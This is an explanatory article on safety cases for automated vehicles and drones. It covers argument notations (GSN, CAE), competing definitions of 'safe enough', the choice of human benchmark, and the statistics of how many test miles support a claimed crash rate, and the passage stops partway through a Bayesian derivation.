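# Safety Cases for Self-Driving Vehicles and Drones: How Test Evidence Supports a Claim of Safety

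## What is a safety case, and why do developers write one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. British industry developed the practice for chemical plants, offshore platforms, railways and military equipment, and developers of self-driving vehicles and drones have since adopted it. They have to persuade regulators, insurers or courts that their product is safe enough, usually before it has driven or flown far enough for its crash record to show whether it is.

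*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) takes its definition of a safety case from UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products. Under that definition, the argument and its evidence must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and must show that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. A safety case for driving on city streets by day therefore doesn't show that the same car is safe on a motorway at night.

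For road vehicles, the system is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Its developer designs it for a certain set of places, roads, speeds, weather, light and traffic, called its operational design domain (ODD). The car industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5, and only a Level 5 system would have an unlimited ODD. A driverless taxi is a Level 4 system, so within its ODD it steers, brakes, watches the road and deals with its own failures without needing anyone in the car to take over.

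ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle (ISO, 2022). A car that brakes hard for no reason creates a hazard; whether anyone gets hurt depends on who is driving behind it and how fast they react. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after the developer has applied every safety measure, and it is never zero. The automotive standards therefore define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable in a certain context "according to valid societal moral concepts". To apply this definition, a developer sets an acceptance criterion, a condition (often a number) that the residual risk has to meet.

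### A small argument, taken apart

A hypothetical company runs a small robotaxi service in one city, where human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles. The company wants to carry passengers with no human driver, by day, on city streets, and it claims its taxis will have at most 1 injury crash per million miles.

The company wants to claim that its service is acceptably safe. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the British safety consultancy Adelard, point out that evidence can neither support nor refute a claim this vague, so a developer has to break it into sub-claims until evidence bears directly on the lowest ones. The company first replaces "acceptably safe" with "at most 1 injury crash per million miles", both inside the ODD it has described and on the few occasions when a taxi strays outside it.

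Even for this small step, the company has to explain why half the human rate is good enough. It also needs a reason to trust the figure of 2. If that figure comes from police reports, which miss some minor injuries, while the company counts every injury its cars record, the two numbers measure different things. If the company takes for granted that both counts work the same way, it is making an assumption, which is a statement the argument relies on without supporting it. A careful author writes the assumption down so that a reviewer can challenge it.

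Next the company divides its allowance of 1 crash per million miles among three sub-claims:

- Collisions in ordinary driving, inside the ODD and with every part working, come to at most 0.7 per million miles.
- Failures of parts, such as a dead sensor or a frozen computer, add at most 0.2.
- Excursions beyond the ODD, such as sudden fog or a trip that runs on into dusk, add at most 0.1.

The argument assumes that every injury crash belongs to one of these groups, so the rates add up to 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.0. This reasoning is easy to check, but it is also easy to overlook a type of crash. For example, a passenger who opens a door into a passing cyclist causes an injury that fits none of the three groups. If such injuries count as crashes, all three sub-claims can be true while the top claim is false.

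The company supports the lowest-level claims directly with evidence. For ordinary driving, it offers road-test records and simulation results. For failures, it offers an analysis of how often each part fails and track tests in which engineers disconnect a sensor and check whether the car stops safely. For excursions outside the ODD, it offers weather records and tests of the software that detects the ODD's edge. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division near the top of its template for any autonomous system, with one claim for operation inside the defined context and another for operation outside it. The second claim is needed because conditions such as fog can take a vehicle outside its ODD.

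If the groups are complete and the three rates are right, the total follows by arithmetic. But the step from test records to "at most 0.7" is inductive, because the records support the figure without guaranteeing it. Wagner and Carlan note that arguments in safety cases are usually inductive, and most of the difficulty in judging a case for a driverless car lies in these inductive steps.

A specific reason to doubt a safety case is called a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which give reason to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which give reason to doubt a claim without showing that it is false. For the robotaxi company, a run of injury crashes during testing would rebut the claim of 0.7, while finding that pedestrians in the simulator never run would undercut it.

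### Two ways to draw it

An argument this short fits on a page of prose. The arguments in real safety cases run to hundreds of claims, and engineers draw them as diagrams so that a reader can see what each claim depends on.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) began at the University of York in the early 1990s, influenced by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on arguments. Its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional body. Claims appear as "goals" in rectangles, and references to evidence as "solutions" in circles. A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which describes the reasoning between a goal and the goals beneath it. Lines with solid arrowheads show support, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context, assumptions and justifications. An author who draws two goals under a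 third is claiming that the lower two, if true, are enough to establish the upper one. The rules forbid loops, so no goal can support itself. A hollow diamond under a goal marks an undeveloped line of argument, which makes unfinished work easier to track.

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has fewer kinds of symbol and is stricter about the steps between them. Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) used it in *Disruptive innovations and disruptive assurance* to outline a case for an experimental autonomous vehicle. They list five permitted kinds of step, or "blocks", drawn from a study of actual safety cases. Concretion makes a claim more precise, as when "acceptably safe" becomes "at most 1". Decomposition divides a claim into parts. Substitution replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent one, such as replacing a claim about the released taxis with one about the test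 cars. Calculation computes or proves a value, and evidence incorporation links a claim to a result that directly supports it. Each block can carry a side claim justifying the step.

| Piece of the robotaxi argument | In GSN | In CAE |
|---|---|---|
| The service is acceptably safe | Top goal | Top claim |
| Daytime, on the city's streets | Context attached to the goal | Part of the claim's wording |
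| At most 1 injury crash per million miles | Goal under the top goal | Claim that results from a concretion |
| Half the human rate is good enough | Justification (oval marked J) | Side claim of the concretion |
| Both crash counts work the same way | Assumption (oval marked A) | Claim with no support beneath it |
| The crash groups are complete, so their rates add | Strategy | Decomposition, with completeness as its side claim |
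| Track-test report on sensor failures | Solution | Evidence |

In practice, GSN and CAE differ in where an argument's weak points show. The strategy symbol is optional in GSN, so an author may connect goals directly without stating the reasoning. A full CAE diagram has a place for the reason behind every step, though Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that authors often omit side claims from an outline for brevity. Neither notation improves a bad argument, and SCSC explicitly states that using GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

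### Why a test report is not yet an argument

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that the finished product is safe in its intended use. Suppose the robotaxi's specification requires it to detect a pedestrian at 60 metres in daylight. The car passes every verification test on a track with an adult-sized dummy. Then someone crosses a street carrying a mattress, and the car mistakes the mattress for a parked object. The car met its requirement, but the requirement was incomplete. ISO calls this an insufficiency of specification and gives the example of an unusual road sign that the system cannot process because the specification omitted it. Verification alone cannot expose such a gap, because engineers check the car against the same incomplete specification.

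Evidence can also be about either process or product. Process evidence covers how people built the system, such as who reviewed the hazard analysis, how the team controlled software changes, and whether anyone checked the test tools. Product evidence covers how the finished system behaves. Good process lowers the chance of mistakes that testing missed, but review records cannot establish a crash rate, such as 0.7 crashes per million miles. Product evidence can, for the software and conditions that the company tested. However, applying that rate to the released taxis requires process evidence that they run the same software as the test cars. Without it, the company cannot use its test miles to support a claim about the taxis' safety.

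Suppose the company gives a regulator a complete, accurate report showing that its car passed all 5,000 simulated scenarios. The regulator still does not know whether the scenarios resemble this city's streets, whether the simulated car brakes like the real one, what counted as a pass, or how to convert 5,000 passes into a rate of injury crashes per million miles. The company needs a separate claim, with its own support, to address each of these gaps.

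Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, think the car industry is prone to this mistake. In their experience, many developers still leave the safety argument until the other work is finished and expect it to emerge from the documents that the standards require. But people who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around whatever they have. Loba and colleagues favour an older scheme from Tim Kelly, who developed much of GSN at York. In this scheme, the team writes a preliminary version of the argument after reviewing the system's requirements, an interim version after the initial design and early validation, and an operational version before the product enters service. The robotaxi company would then notice in its first months, while changing the car was still cheap, that it had no evidence about dusk.

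Developers continue writing the safety case after release. Wagner and Carlan want them to tie each claim to a safety performance indicator, a measurement taken in service that shows whether the claim still holds. A count of trips that run past sunset would be a suitable indicator for the company's claim about excursions.

### From oil platforms to driverless cars

Wagner and Carlan trace the safety case to British rules on major accident hazards at chemical sites, which required operators to set out in writing the hazards of their sites and how they dealt with them. Safety cases became famous after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that the operator of every installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this a legal duty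 in 1992. Operators now had to show that the whole platform was safe, whereas under detailed rules they could comply with each rule without ever having to show this. Railway operators in Britain came under a similar duty in 1994. Loba and colleagues note that defence standards have for decades required suppliers to start the safety argument as early as possible and develop it along with the equipment.

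Carmakers were late to adopt safety cases, partly because they could rely on established standards and long experience with ordinary cars. Developers of driverless cars lack that support. Bloomfield and colleagues observed in 2019 that developers could not justify an autonomous system by complying with standards when hardly any validated standards existed, and that evidence from trials and driving experience was unlikely to be enough by itself. An explicit argument lets a developer combine many kinds of evidence and see where more is needed.

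Developers also have legal reasons to write a safety case. Loba and colleagues assume that vehicles on open roads will eventually have accidents, after which a court may review the company's reasons for release. Regulators have begun to ask for this reasoning in advance. Draft United Nations rules on automated driving rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, the draft regulation on vehicle approval will be considered adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months.

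Four standards cover the technical side. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, such as a steering computer that fails in a bend. It expressly excludes the normal performance of a working system (ISO, 2026). The 2018 edition is current, and a draft of at least one part of its successor went to ballot in October 2026. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, as when a working emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. Its first edition, from 2022, is current, and ISO has approved work on a second. UL 4600 covers the safety case itself. When it was first published in April 2020, Phil Koopman of the consultancy Edge Case Research told Mobility Engineering, in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL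 Standards & Engagement, 2023) announced the current edition, which added driverless trucks. ISO/TS 5083, published in April 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying, validating and operating automated driving systems of Levels 3 and 4 (ISO, 2025). A Level 3 system still needs a person ready to take over.

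## What exactly does "safe enough" claim?

The automotive standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk but do not specify how much risk is reasonable, so developers and regulators have used several different claims of what is safe enough. These claims need different evidence, and the same robotaxi can satisfy one and fail another.

### The competing claims

Absence of unreasonable risk is the broadest claim, because it covers every source of harm. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo, an American robotaxi company, sorts hazards into architectural ones (the placement of the sensors leaves a blind spot), behavioural ones (the car drives too close to other road users) and in-service operational ones (an intruder gets into the car). Each group needs its own acceptance criteria. Crash statistics can't support the whole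 claim, because a fleet with an excellent crash record might still have too many battery fires.

A positive risk balance is a narrower claim, that automated vehicles do less harm overall than human drivers would have done in their place. To support it, a developer needs rates of harm for its vehicles and for human drivers, and grounds for thinking the two comparable. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) makes a similar comparison, defining unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is "increased compared to a manually driven vehicle" in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The definition includes no margin, so a robotaxi exactly as dangerous as a human-driven taxi would not count as an unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended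 these rules in March 2026, mainly to add requirements for automated valet parking, but left the definition unchanged.

The United Nations rules of 2026 use a different comparison. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the January draft, which requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". When the rules were adopted in June, UN News (2026) reported that automated driving must match or exceed that of a competent human driver. The competent and careful driver is a standard of conduct, whereas real crash rates include drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A developer who makes this claim has to show how such a driver would behave in particular situations, and that its own system does at least as well.

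Britain considered several standards before choosing a similar one. In a 2022 report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission discussed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause a fault accident, or safer than the average driver. Some people they consulted thought all three were too low. The government's draft principles of June 2026 require safety at least equivalent to that of careful and competent drivers. According to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, the principles describe such drivers through five themes, including anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles* (2026) reported that this standard is meant to be higher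 than that of the average human driver.

Another long-standing British principle is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The developer must take every further precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk it removes. The evidence is a list of possible improvements, with the cost and benefit of each and the reason for rejecting any that were not adopted. Suppose the robotaxi company could add a side camera to each of its 100 cars for $1,000 per car, and this would prevent two injury crashes over the cameras' lifetime. That is $50,000 per crash prevented, and a company that refused to spend it would struggle to show that its risk is ALARP. But a company could take every practicable precaution and still have taxis more dangerous than human drivers, so engineers usually combine ALARP with an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost.

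The remaining option is to fix a rate of harm in advance. A footnote to the EU regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. The Commission based the figure on accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars, and manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. With a fixed rate, the developer doesn't have to argue about which human drivers to compare with, because whoever set the rate has already decided that.

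### Making the claim testable

In February 2026, two groups that seldom agree wrote to the American road safety regulator with the same complaint about the UN draft's wording. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, called a comparison with a hypothetical human driver "by itself insufficient without objective evaluation criteria". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the United States, objected that the draft gave no baseline and no way to demonstrate equivalence. Consumer Reports asks for independent assessment of the developer's claims, but the Alliance doubts that outside review would remove the subjectivity and wants measurable criteria that manufacturers can use to certify their own vehicles.

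The proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the "competent and careful driver" as a general concept and would require manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Manufacturers could choose to compare their system with a reference driver or with a description of good driving behaviour, or combine the two, and the guidance favours neither method. The developer therefore still has to turn "competent and careful driver" into a claim that a test could show to be false.

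For the robotaxi company, "safer than human drivers" becomes testable once it has made five choices.

The company has to choose which harm to count. It counts injury crashes, in which at least one person suffers any injury. Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), and the company could have set a higher threshold. A low threshold gives it more events to count but can hide a change in severity. For example, suppose the human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles, 1% of them fatal, and the taxis have 1 per million miles, 3% of them fatal. The taxis would have half the injury crash rate, but their fatal crash rate would be 50% higher, at 0.03 per million miles instead of 0.02. A separate criterion for deaths and serious injuries would reveal this.

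The claim also needs a unit of exposure. The company uses miles driven without a human driver, including miles with no passenger. If 40 per cent of its miles are empty, 1 injury crash per million miles is about 1.7 per million miles with a passenger aboard. For someone who would otherwise have driven the trip, that is a much smaller improvement on a rate of 2. The EU's indicative rate is per hour, so the rate it allows per mile depends on speed: one death per 200 million miles for a taxi averaging 20 mph, but one per 600 million for a lorry averaging 60 mph.

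The human benchmark is 2 injury crashes per million miles, from drivers on the same streets at the same hours. The fleet's rate must be at most half that, or 1 per million miles. Some margin is prudent because the benchmark may be wrong. If the true human rate were 1.5, a fleet at 1 would still be better. There is also public pressure for a margin. The law firm HF quotes the Law Commission's finding that some thought self-driving vehicles would have to be "substantially safer than human drivers to gain public acceptance". In a Consumer Reports survey from December 2024, 68 per cent of American adults wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for traditional ones. Neither finding shows that one half is the right margin.

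Finally, the company sets a confidence level of 95 per cent. It will accept its claim only if a fleet with a true rate above 1 would produce results this good less than 5 per cent of the time.

The full claim is now that the released taxis, driving on the city's streets by day, have at most 1 crash involving any injury per million driverless miles, compared with 2 for human drivers on the same streets at the same hours, and that the evidence supports this with 95 per cent confidence.

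This sentence combines two things that ISO 21448 separates, the acceptance criterion and the validation target. Favarò and colleagues quote the standard's description of the validation target as a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met". The robotaxi company's acceptance criterion is the rate of at most 1, which describes how the taxis will behave in service and which nobody can observe before launch. The validation target is a test result that the company can observe, such as 3 million miles without an injury crash. The next section derives that figure.

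A fleet can meet the target without meeting the criterion. With a true rate of 1.5, it fails the criterion but still has about a 1 per cent chance of driving 3 million miles without an injury crash. The opposite error is more likely: a fleet with a true rate of 0.5 meets the criterion but has about a 78 per cent chance of missing the target because of at least one injury crash over the same distance. The company can make this second error less likely by choosing a longer test that allows a few crashes, but it shouldn't loosen the criterion to suit the test. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to define acceptance criteria first and derive the validation targets from them, taking into account accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art.

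### Which human drivers?

The company's choice of benchmark can change whether its taxis count as safe enough. In the table below, the taxis always have 1 injury crash per million miles, and only the rate for human drivers changes. All the figures are invented.

| Human benchmark | Human injury crashes per million miles | Taxis' rate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers on the city's streets, police reports | 2.0 | 50% lower |
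| Attentive, sober drivers on the same streets, police reports | 1.3 | 25% lower |
| All drivers nationally, police reports | 1.2 | 17% lower |
| All drivers on the city's streets, including unreported crashes | 3.0 | 67% lower |

The figure for attentive, sober drivers assumes that drunk or distracted drivers account for 10 per cent of the miles and 40 per cent of the injury crashes. The other drivers then have 1.2 crashes in 0.9 million miles, or about 1.3 per million. The right row to use depends on the claim. For a claim that the city will have fewer injuries, it is the average driver, because taxis replace trips by drunk drivers as well as sober ones. This assumes that the taxis replace a representative sample of trips. If most passengers would otherwise have taken the bus, the benefit is smaller or absent. A company that claims to match a competent and careful driver should instead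 use the figure for attentive, sober drivers.

National crash rates include motorways, which have few injury crashes per mile, so comparing a self-driving city taxi with them makes it look worse than it is. For deaths, the comparison often makes the taxi look safer than it is, because fast rural roads raise the national rate. A benchmark from the streets where the taxi drives avoids both errors, but the sample is smaller and noisier.

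If police reports miss one injury crash in three, the true human rate in the city is 3. A company that counts every injury crash involving its own taxis but uses the police figure for humans therefore understates its advantage. It would overstate its advantage if it counted only the taxi crashes reported to the police and compared them with an estimate of all human crashes. The draft UN guidance sensibly recommends care in selecting, processing and interpreting data on driver populations, but it leaves these decisions to the manufacturer.

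### Can a better average still be unacceptable?

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer most closely associated with UL 4600, argues that a fleet may have fewer injuries overall than human drivers and still increase the risk to people who faced less of it before.

Suppose human drivers' 2 injury crashes per million miles consist of 0.3 that injure pedestrians and 1.7 that injure only people in vehicles. The taxis have 0.5 of each. Their total is 1, as the company claimed, but only people in vehicles are safer, and the taxis injure pedestrians two-thirds more often than human drivers do. The average would be the same even if the extra victims were mostly children, whom the sensors detect less reliably because they are small. The EU's definition of unreasonable risk refers to the overall level of risk, so a fleet like this one could arguably be acceptable under it.

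Koopman's objection also covers single events. If a taxi drives through a red light in clear weather and hits someone on the crossing, the company may point out that its fleet is still below 1 injury crash per million miles. A human driver who did the same would not escape blame by having a better-than-average record. The objection also applies to defects the company already knows about. Every taxi runs the same software, so if one mistakes a person carrying a mattress for a parked object, the others will too. A company that leaves the fault in place because its average is still good enough has decided to let the next such crash happen. American law gives this part of the objection some support. Consumer Reports notes that regulators there mostly decide whether a risk is unreasonable by investigating defects and breaches of standards, so a good average is not enough to show that a risk is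 acceptable.

Developers can answer much of this by using aggregate criteria and event-level criteria together. An aggregate criterion limits a rate over the whole fleet, while an event-level criterion can be applied to a single situation. Favarò and colleagues include this distinction in Waymo's framework, along with severity and whether the car started a conflict or responded to someone else's. Waymo now uses twelve acceptance criteria to decide on a release. The robotaxi company could keep its limit of 1, add a limit of 0.3 for crashes that injure pedestrians, and require its taxis to stop for a visible pedestrian in every test.

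The EU regulation contains criteria of both kinds. It defines overall risk and also requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town to avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. The vehicle must also give people outside it at least as much protection as the people inside.

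For a vehicle that cuts in ahead, the duty to avoid a collision depends on the time left before impact. With seated and belted passengers, it applies when that time exceeds

v / 2β + ρ + τ / 2

where v is the closing speed, β is braking of 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1 seconds allowed for starting to brake, and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes need to reach full force. At a closing speed of 30 km/h (8.33 m/s) this gives 0.69 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.94 seconds, provided that the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in. For human drivers approaching a turning driverless car, the same regulation assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. In this situation the automated car has to do something that a competent and careful human could not.

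Limits on speeds and times like these also let an event-level rule be strict without demanding the impossible. The draft UN text required that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance called this unachievable because sensors get obscured, other road users act unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. Regulators can ask for more at very low speeds. The 2026 amendment requires a car under automated valet parking, which may not exceed 30 km/h, to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path ahead.

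Rates are still needed alongside event-level criteria. The taxis might pass every individual test and still injure more pedestrians because they stop more often in places where people step into the road. Only a separate rate for pedestrians would reveal that, and the company needs more miles to estimate it because such crashes are rarer. A single crash also does not disprove a claimed rate. In a 2021 post on his blog, Safe Autonomy, Koopman considers a budget of one incident per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one the budget allows, so the developer has to look for a trend across the whole fleet.

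There is also a moral case for introducing automated vehicles as soon as they are safer on average than human drivers. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made it in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They modelled many possible futures and compared introducing the vehicles when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early introduction generally saved more lives, in some futures hundreds of thousands over several decades, because people kept dying in ordinary crashes during the wait.

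By this reasoning, the robotaxi company should launch despite the extra pedestrian injuries. Every million taxi miles would prevent 1.2 crashes that injure people in vehicles and add 0.2 that injure pedestrians. More crash data will not settle whether this trade-off is acceptable, because someone who cares only about the total should accept it, while someone who thinks pedestrians have a claim not to be put at greater risk for other people's benefit should reject it.

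The company could also change this version before launching it, without waiting for a nearly perfect one. If driving more slowly near crossings would bring the pedestrian rate back to 0.3 and add a minute to each trip, it could launch with the lower speed and keep most of the benefit. The RAND argument is strong against a demand for near-perfection but much weaker against fixing a known fault that is easy to repair, which ALARP would require anyway. The argument also depends on the vehicles being safer on average, which the company still has to show before launch.

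## How many miles would prove the claim by driving alone?

The robotaxi company's validation target of 3 million miles without an injury crash comes from the Poisson process, a standard model of rare events. In this model, crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate.

Let λ be the number of crashes per mile and m the number of miles driven. Suppose the m miles consist of n short stretches, each with a crash probability of λm/n. The chance that all n stretches are free of crashes is (1 − λm/n)ⁿ. As the stretches get shorter and more numerous, this approaches

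P(no crashes) = e^(−λm)

A fleet with a true rate of 1 per million miles will have 3 crashes in 3 million miles on average, so its chance of having none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. A worse fleet has a smaller chance. Setting the probability at exactly 5 per cent gives a general rule for the distance a fleet has to drive without a crash:

m = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3 / λ

ISO 21448 contains the same formula in an annex on automatic emergency braking (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*).

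The 95 per cent confidence describes the test, not the probability that this company's fleet is good enough, which also depends on how likely the fleet was to be good enough before the test.

### Allowing for a few crashes

If the fleet has k crashes, the company looks for the rate at which k or fewer would be only 5 per cent likely. It adds up the Poisson probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k crashes, and solves

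Σ e^(−λm) (λm)^i / i! = 0.05, for i from 0 to k

The solution is the upper bound on the rate:

λ = χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) / 2m

Here χ²(0.95; 2k + 2) is the value that a chi-square variable with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom falls below 95 per cent of the time. Any statistics program can calculate it. For two crashes it is 12.59, and half of that is about 6.3. If the company has had two injury crashes, it therefore needs about 6.3 million miles to support a rate of at most 1 per million.

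| Injury crashes allowed | Miles needed (millions) | Chance that a fleet with a true rate of 0.5 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 31% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 77% |

In every row, a fleet with a true rate of 1 has a 5 per cent chance of passing. A company that believes its true rate is about 0.5 should plan for roughly the mileage in the last row.

It has to choose the row before it starts. Suppose it plans for 3.0 million miles without a crash, has one, and drives on to 4.7 million hoping for no more. If that fails too, it continues to 6.3 million. Each stage looks like a valid test at 95 per cent confidence, but a fleet with a true rate of 1 crash per million miles now has a 9 per cent chance of passing one of the three, instead of 5 per cent for a single test. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule out extending a failed test.

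The company can drive these distances. If each of its 100 taxis drives 50,000 miles a year, the fleet covers 6.3 million miles in 15 months and 17 million in about three and a half years. Showing that the taxis meet a limit of 0.3 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles takes 10 million miles without one. Fatal crashes are rarer still. If human drivers have 0.02 per million miles, showing that the taxis match them takes 150 million miles without a fatal crash, or 30 years.

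### Deaths, and the price of showing "better"

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND made this calculation using the American rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no more deadly. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same calculation gives only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Driverless fleets are now much larger than the 55 test cars Google had at the time, and a later section covers their record.

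The 275 million miles is a minimum, and a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would probably fail the test. If its true death rate were 20 per cent below theirs, it would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have a 9 per cent chance of none.

To find how far such a fleet would have to drive, Kalra and Paddock use

n = λ₁ × ((z₁ + z₂) / (λ₀ − λ₁))²

where λ₀ is the human rate, λ₁ is the fleet's true rate, z₁ is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence, and z₂ sets the test's power, the chance that a fleet this good passes. With 50 per cent power, z₂ is zero and the answer is 5 billion miles. With 80 per cent power, z₂ is 0.842 and the answer is 11 billion, or 518 years for the same 100 cars. The arithmetic is right, but the formula is an approximation that uses the fleet's smaller random variation where it should partly use that of the human rate. Correcting this gives about 13 billion.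 Even on the lower figure, the vehicles would kill about 99 people during the test.

The formula for the required distance divides by the square of the gap λ₀ − λ₁, so halving the gap makes the test about four times as long. For a fleet 5 per cent safer than human drivers, the required distance is 215 billion miles.

Showing that a fleet is better than human drivers also takes more miles than showing it is "no worse", which in statistics usually means not worse by more than a stated margin. Kalra and Paddock mention such a test without working it out. With a margin of 20 per cent, the fleet's record has to rule out a rate of 1.31 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.09. If the fleet's true rate is 0.87, this doubles the gap between the true rate and the rate to be ruled out, and the distance needed falls from 11 billion miles to just under 3 billion. However, the test could also pass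 a fleet slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

The robotaxi company faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Suppose its true rate is 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. To show that its rate is below the human rate of 2, it can drive 3.1 million miles and allow up to two injury crashes, with a 79 per cent chance of passing. To show that it is twice as safe as human drivers, with a rate below 1, it needs 17 million miles for about the same chance of passing, which is more than five times as much driving.

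The human rate used in all these figures is an estimate, and it changes over time. In 1994, for example, Americans had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. The figures treat the rate as known, and allowing for its uncertainty makes the distances even longer.

### What a clean record predicts

Aviation engineers met the problem decades earlier. The usual requirement for airliners was fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour, and software had begun to control safety-critical functions. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked what a test without failures can say about the future of such a system. They assumed an observer with no useful prior knowledge of the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed that the observer's probability of a further time t without failure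 is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing thus has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of running for another 10⁹ hours, it would first have to run without failing for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a robotaxi fleet with 3 million crash-free miles has an even chance of driving another 3 million without a crash, and a 95 per cent chance of driving another 158,000.

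Finding and fixing faults during the test does not remove the limit. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose average time between failures reached 289 time units after testing for 22 times that long, and 1,054 time units after testing for 70 times that long. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only more driving or flying without failure would rule that out.

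Later writers often cited Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper for a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied having set one, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulator and the program used to identify failures could be trusted.

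### Adding what the company knew before the test

The 1993 paper concluded that a feasible test can give high confidence only if the assessor held strong beliefs beforehand. Before they drive, developers have already reviewed the design, tested the parts and run simulations, and Bayesian statistics can include what they learned. The assessor states a prior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible crash rate before the test, and then updates it with the results.

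Few engineers can justify a full prior distribution. When a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior's shape, so an arbitrary choice can make a dangerous system look safe. In conservative Bayesian inference, instead of specifying a full prior, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, then calculates the prior that fits those statements and is least favourable to the claim.

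*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to the RAND problem. The claim to be tested is that the vehicles' death rate is at most the human rate, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. The developers have aimed for a rate a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, and are 90 per cent confident before road testing that they have achieved it. The assessor also assumes that no vehicle can have a death rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

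Infinitely many curves fit these statements. If the test produces no deaths, the worst one has just two points:

- It puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at the goal ε. This is the highest rate that still meets the goal, so a record without deaths does the least to support it.
- It puts the other 10 per cent just above p. A vehicle there makes the claim false, and it is harder to expose by driving than any more dangerous vehicle.

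Nothing lies between ε and p, where it would make the claim more probable. After n miles without a death, the probability that the claim is true is at least

0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

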